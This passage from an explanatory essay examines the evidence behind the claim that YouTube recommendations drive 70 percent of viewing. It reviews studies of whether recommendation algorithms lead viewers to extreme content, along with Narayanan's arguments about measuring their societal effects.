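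*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest thing to an experiment in removing recommendations. The researchers built an app that plays YouTube videos and gave it to 46 Americans for three weeks. The app opened on recommendations for one week, opened on a search box for another, and let participants switch between the two for a third. A dissertation on the project, *Designing to Support Sense of Agency for Time Spent on Digital Interfaces*, reports that the search-first version gave people a greater sense of control without reducing the time they spent in the app. This fits the idea that people replace recommended viewing with videos they search for. However, a week's viewing by 46 people varies far too much to rule out a loss of 10 or 20 percent. The researchers also recruited people who wanted to change how they used YouTube, and who may not respond as other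 viewers would.

Results from other platforms suggest that recommendations could have a larger effect on viewing where an algorithm fills a continuous feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) cites experiments in which usage and engagement fell by roughly 20 to 50 percent when people deactivated Facebook or switched from an algorithmic to a chronological feed. That range is too broad to apply to YouTube because it combines different measures and includes people who left the platform entirely. The paper's own experiment took place on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. Changing at most one in 400 recommendations raised total usage by about 2 percent in the week the changes were made. YouTube's Shorts feed works similarly, so Shorts viewing may depend more on the algorithm than other YouTube viewing does.

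## What have the figures been used to argue, and do the arguments hold?

Writers on AI and social media have mostly used the 70 percent figure to argue that algorithms already direct a large part of human attention and that they lead people to extreme videos. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a different argument, about the effects of these algorithms on society as a whole, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. His argument hardly depends on the figure.

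### 700 million hours a day

Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendation system in 2010 and 2011 and later criticised it publicly. In his WIRED article *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (2019), he wrote that people spend 700 million hours a day watching videos that YouTube's algorithm recommends. That is 70 percent of the billion hours a day that YouTube claimed at the time. WBUR (2019), a Boston public radio station, had given both of YouTube's figures three months earlier on the page for a programme with Chaslot as a guest. The 700 million almost certainly comes from multiplying those two figures, so it adds no evidence that the 70 percent is right.

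The same multiplication appears in writing on AI safety. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a project that asks people to compare YouTube videos and judge which should be widely recommended. Its introduction says that 70 percent of YouTube's billion daily hours in 2019 "resulted from algorithmic recommendations". The source is CNET's January 2018 report, so the date is a year too late, and "resulted from" suggests that people would not otherwise have spent that time watching. The paper then cites earlier work to argue that algorithms with this much influence will inevitably have large-scale unwanted side effects unless people invest heavily in making them beneficial.

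Other writers have been less careful. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of a talk by Chaslot describes about 70 percent of the hours as "watched by automated systems", which can't be what he meant. *EmoTrack* (2026), a paper about an app that helps people reflect on their online behaviour, still gives the 70 percent figure in the present tense.

Whether 700 million hours a day is a large part of human attention depends on the comparison. It comes to 21 minutes a day for each of the about 2 billion users YouTube had at the time. Spread over the world population, it is between five and six minutes a day, or roughly half a percent of waking time. That is still a very large amount for one company's software, and a small flaw in it could affect a great many people.

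The scale argument requires only that recommendations change which videos people watch, even if total viewing stays the same. Suppose YouTube replaced all of a viewer's recommended chess videos with cookery videos, and the viewer watched for just as long. The incremental effect on total viewing would be zero, even though the algorithm had changed what the viewer watched. An attributed share doesn't measure this influence either, because it includes videos the viewer would have picked anyway.

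Netflix's 2025 holdback test gives some idea of how much viewing changes when recommendations change. Aridor and colleagues found that the updates made recommendations 5.7 percent less concentrated on a few titles, but plays only 1.2 percent less concentrated. Viewing moved from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, but much less than the recommendations did. If YouTube's viewers behave similarly, its algorithm influences what people watch during those 700 million hours but doesn't fully determine it.

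Some writers make the scale argument without either company's percentage. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon urged people who want to do as much good as possible to work on recommender systems that better serve their users' values. They put use at about a billion hours a day on Facebook, more than a billion on YouTube and 140 million on Netflix. Their round total of 2.4 billion hours a day adds up to 100 million years every year. They reasoned that if better recommendations improved that time by even 1 percent, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually.

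Vendrov and Nixon acknowledged that recommender systems don't account for all of this time. If we count only 70 percent of YouTube's hours, 80 percent of Netflix's and the 950 million hours a day that Chaslot's WIRED article attributes to Facebook's news feed, the total is about 1.8 billion hours and the estimated benefit falls by about a quarter. This correction hardly matters, because the 1 percent improvement is a guess and they thought their result could easily be a hundred times too low or too high. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument didn't depend on that evidence, because they mostly hoped that work on recommender systems would help people align more powerful AI.

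### Do recommendations lead people to extreme videos?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known version of the harm argument in 2018. According to Columbia Journalism Review, she found that when she searched for political content, YouTube always recommended something more extreme. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps refilling its customers' plates with sugary, fatty food. The customers come to want even more sugar and fat, and the managers say they are only serving what people ask for. Tufekci also drew on Chaslot's research.

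Even if recommendations keep getting more extreme, the 70 percent figure doesn't show that YouTube is radicalising people in huge numbers. It covers viewing of every kind, including music, sport and children's cartoons. News and political channels made up only about 3 percent of watch time in the earlier Nielsen study, so recommendations could account for 70 percent of all viewing whether they led to every political video watched or to none. To test the harm argument, researchers have to look at which videos YouTube recommends and to whom.

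*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reviews studies of real browsing, which found that people mostly reach extreme content through subscriptions and links from other websites. This gives some reason to doubt that the algorithm leads people to it. The algorithm may still play a part, since somebody may have subscribed to a channel after first seeing it in a recommendation.

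*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of what the algorithm itself contributes. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from Nielsen's records of American desktop users in 2021 and 2022. Ninety-three came from a category of mostly far-right news viewing, which made up only about 1 percent of the larger set of histories they had sampled. The other 32 came from people who watched almost only centrist channels.

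For each history, four bots (automated YouTube accounts) watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three stopped copying the person and followed simple rules. One always played the top "Up Next" video, another picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this up to three times per history and scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

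The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for those who watched the most far-right material. In a regression that allowed for each person's earlier viewing, the baseline gap was 0.047 points for the homepage, 0.029 for "Up Next" and 0.016 for the sidebar, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by another 0.002 to 0.003 points. The gap didn't change over the next 60 videos, so there was no sign that following recommendations for longer led to more extreme ones.

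The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube responds when somebody's interests change. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

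This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube drags passive viewers toward extremism, at least since 2019. It is weaker evidence about people who choose actively. The comparison bot copied what a real person had watched, and that person may have found many of those videos through recommendations. If someone always picks the most extreme of the 30 videos in the sidebar, a bot that picks from the same 30 at random will watch more moderate videos, and the difference will look like the effect of the person's preferences. Yet that person found every video in the sidebar and might have watched far less extreme material without it. None of the bots simulated a viewer who received no recommendations, so the study can't show how much extreme viewing would disappear if YouTube stopped recommending videos.

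Hosseinmardi and colleagues also acknowledge that their data cover only desktop computers, that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and that they gave all videos from a channel the same score. But they got similar results for far-left viewers and for bots that subscribed to the far-right channels that the users they imitated had watched most.

### Studies since 2024

Other researchers object that studies like this one start with people who already have viewing histories. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) examined what YouTube promotes before it has any data on the viewer. They ran more than 12,000 sessions in the French "National News" section during the 2022 presidential campaign, each in a fresh browser with no history. A bot picked a random video from the section, watched it for about five minutes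 and let autoplay choose the next four. The researchers also collected 1.31 million recommendations shown beside the videos.

They found that YouTube favoured its own creators over established news organisations, especially newspapers and radio stations. Among politicians, those from far-left and far-right parties were disproportionately visible, and remained so as the session went on. However, these politicians may have posted more videos than their rivals or already had bigger audiences. The algorithm would then recommend them often even if it ignored how extreme they were. The result is also compatible with the bots experiment, because YouTube could show newcomers more of the political extremes than a newspaper would and still recommend milder videos than a committed far-right viewer picks.

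Recommendations may change what people watch without changing their opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They built a site that resembled YouTube, with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched one video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the split was even. In the fourth experiment, participants watched sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

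The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Liu and colleagues stress that one session of 15 to 30 minutes can't rule out slower effects or effects on a few vulnerable people. Tufekci's argument is about a slower effect, in which viewers' tastes adjust over time. The study still suggests that YouTube is unlikely to change a typical viewer's politics in an evening.

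*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side, although it comes from a different platform. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, Kalra replaced the algorithm's choices with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts, mainly hateful ones about minority groups, fell by 27 percent, which suggests that the algorithm had been showing people more of these posts than random selection would. But use of the app also fell by 35 percent. The result came mainly from the users most interested in toxic posts, who spent less time on the app and went looking for the posts that the random feed didn't show them. Both the algorithm and users' tastes therefore contributed to the exposure, and the company would have lost a lot of business by switching to random posts.

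### YouTube's claims about borderline content

Hosseinmardi and colleagues report YouTube's claim that its 2019 algorithm changes cut watch time on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. The 70 percent figure in YouTube's 2021 post applied only to recommended videos from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

A cut in one source of viewing can have a much smaller effect on the total. Suppose Americans spent 100 hours on borderline videos that YouTube recommended from unfamiliar channels, and 200 hours on borderline videos they reached through subscriptions, searches and outside links. A 70 percent cut in the first group would remove 70 of the 300 hours, or 23 percent. The reduction would be smaller still if some viewers found the same videos another way. YouTube didn't publish the hours watched before the change or explain how it calculated its percentage, so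 outsiders can't work out how much borderline viewing remained.

If the claim is true, it partly supports YouTube's critics, because recommendations must have been sending people to a good deal of borderline material before 2019 for a change in the algorithm to remove so much of it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that earlier accounts of radicalisation may have been more accurate for that period. Nobody can now test this, because it would mean recreating YouTube as it was before the changes. The claim also shows that the overall share is a poor guide to what people were watching. YouTube could have replaced every borderline recommendation with a cooking video without changing the 70 percent of watch time that came from recommendations.

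### Narayanan's argument

Narayanan concentrates on recommendation rather than search because it drives a larger and growing share of engagement, and because platforms control it more fully, since search results have to match what somebody typed. He describes YouTube as "heavily tilted toward algorithms" and cites CNET's 2018 report for this, but he doesn't repeat the 70 percent figure or cite Netflix's 2015 article. His argument depends on recommendations mattering more than search, and would work just as well if they accounted for half of viewing.

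Narayanan distinguishes between controlling what people see and controlling the consequences. Facebook could decide exactly how to rank posts, but it couldn't predict how users and publishers would react. In 2018, it began ranking posts by a score that gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. It wanted people to see more from friends and family, but soon found that the posts spreading fastest were much more likely to contain misinformation. By 2020 it had reduced the weight of a reshare to 1.5 times that of a like. It kept a high weight on comments, which Narayanan thinks probably rewarded divisive posts instead.

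Narayanan also points out that recommendation algorithms are bad at predicting what an individual will do. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5 percent. These rates are compatible with YouTube's 70 percent because they are shares of the recommendations shown, while the 70 percent is a share of viewing. If YouTube recommends 200 videos to someone during an evening and the person watches two of them and nothing else, the success rate is 1 percent, but recommendations account for all of that evening's viewing.

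Weak predictions about individuals can have a large effect when a platform makes billions of them. If YouTube recommends a video to 10 million people and 1 percent watch it, the video gets 100,000 viewers. A change in the algorithm that raised the rate to 1.1 percent would add 10,000 more, though hardly anyone would notice a difference in their own recommendations. Narayanan argues that algorithms are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in aggregate, because they can identify posts with wide appeal and find the right audience for obscure ones.

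In his view, many effects of social media come from the interaction between users and algorithms, so it is a mistake to blame only one of them. He gives the debate about YouTube's "rabbit holes" as an example. This is a problem for the bots experiment, which defines preference as what people watch minus what the algorithm offers. Suppose somebody will watch a conspiracy video only if YouTube recommends it and the topic already interests them. Both are necessary, so subtraction cannot divide the responsibility between them. An experiment can still show what would happen if YouTube changed its recommendations in a particular way, which is often more useful to know.

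Narayanan argues that it is "impossible even in theory" for A/B tests to measure an algorithm's harms to society. In these tests, a company gives a new version of its algorithm to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. The tests can detect whether people use an app more or less over a few days or weeks. Longer tests are possible but rare. Facebook, for example, found that sending more notifications increased use at first but reduced it over a year. But the method assumes that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If an algorithm damages an election, the result affects people in both groups and even people who never use the platform, so the two groups may look the same despite the harm.

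The same problem arises when creators respond to an algorithm. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread. If YouTube had tested a different ranking on 1 percent of its viewers, those viewers would still have chosen from videos made for the old one. The test would have missed most of the improvement that came from changing the ranking for everybody.

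An algorithm could add almost nothing to total viewing and still have a large effect on a country's films or politics, so low estimates of the incremental effect need to be read with some care. The simulated loss of 4 percent of viewing days if Netflix went back to matrix factorization, and the measured gain of 0.37 percent in viewing hours from two months of updates, both describe how members use the existing catalogue. Neither would capture a change in which shows studios make, or in what people talk about with friends who also use Netflix.

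A high attributed share isn't evidence of such effects either. A service could trace 70 percent of its viewing to recommendations and do society no harm, and one with a share of 10 percent could do serious damage if that tenth included most of its news viewing. Narayanan's example of harm to society is that platforms weaken institutions such as journalism and science by rewarding whatever gets attention instead of accuracy or fairness. Neither company's percentage is evidence for or against this.

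His point about A/B tests also doesn't show that the harms exist, and "impossible even in theory" is probably too strong. Researchers could randomise whole towns or countries instead of individual users, or compare places where a platform introduced an algorithm at different times. These studies would be expensive and imprecise and would need the platforms' cooperation, but they could detect some of the effects on communities that ordinary A/B tests miss.
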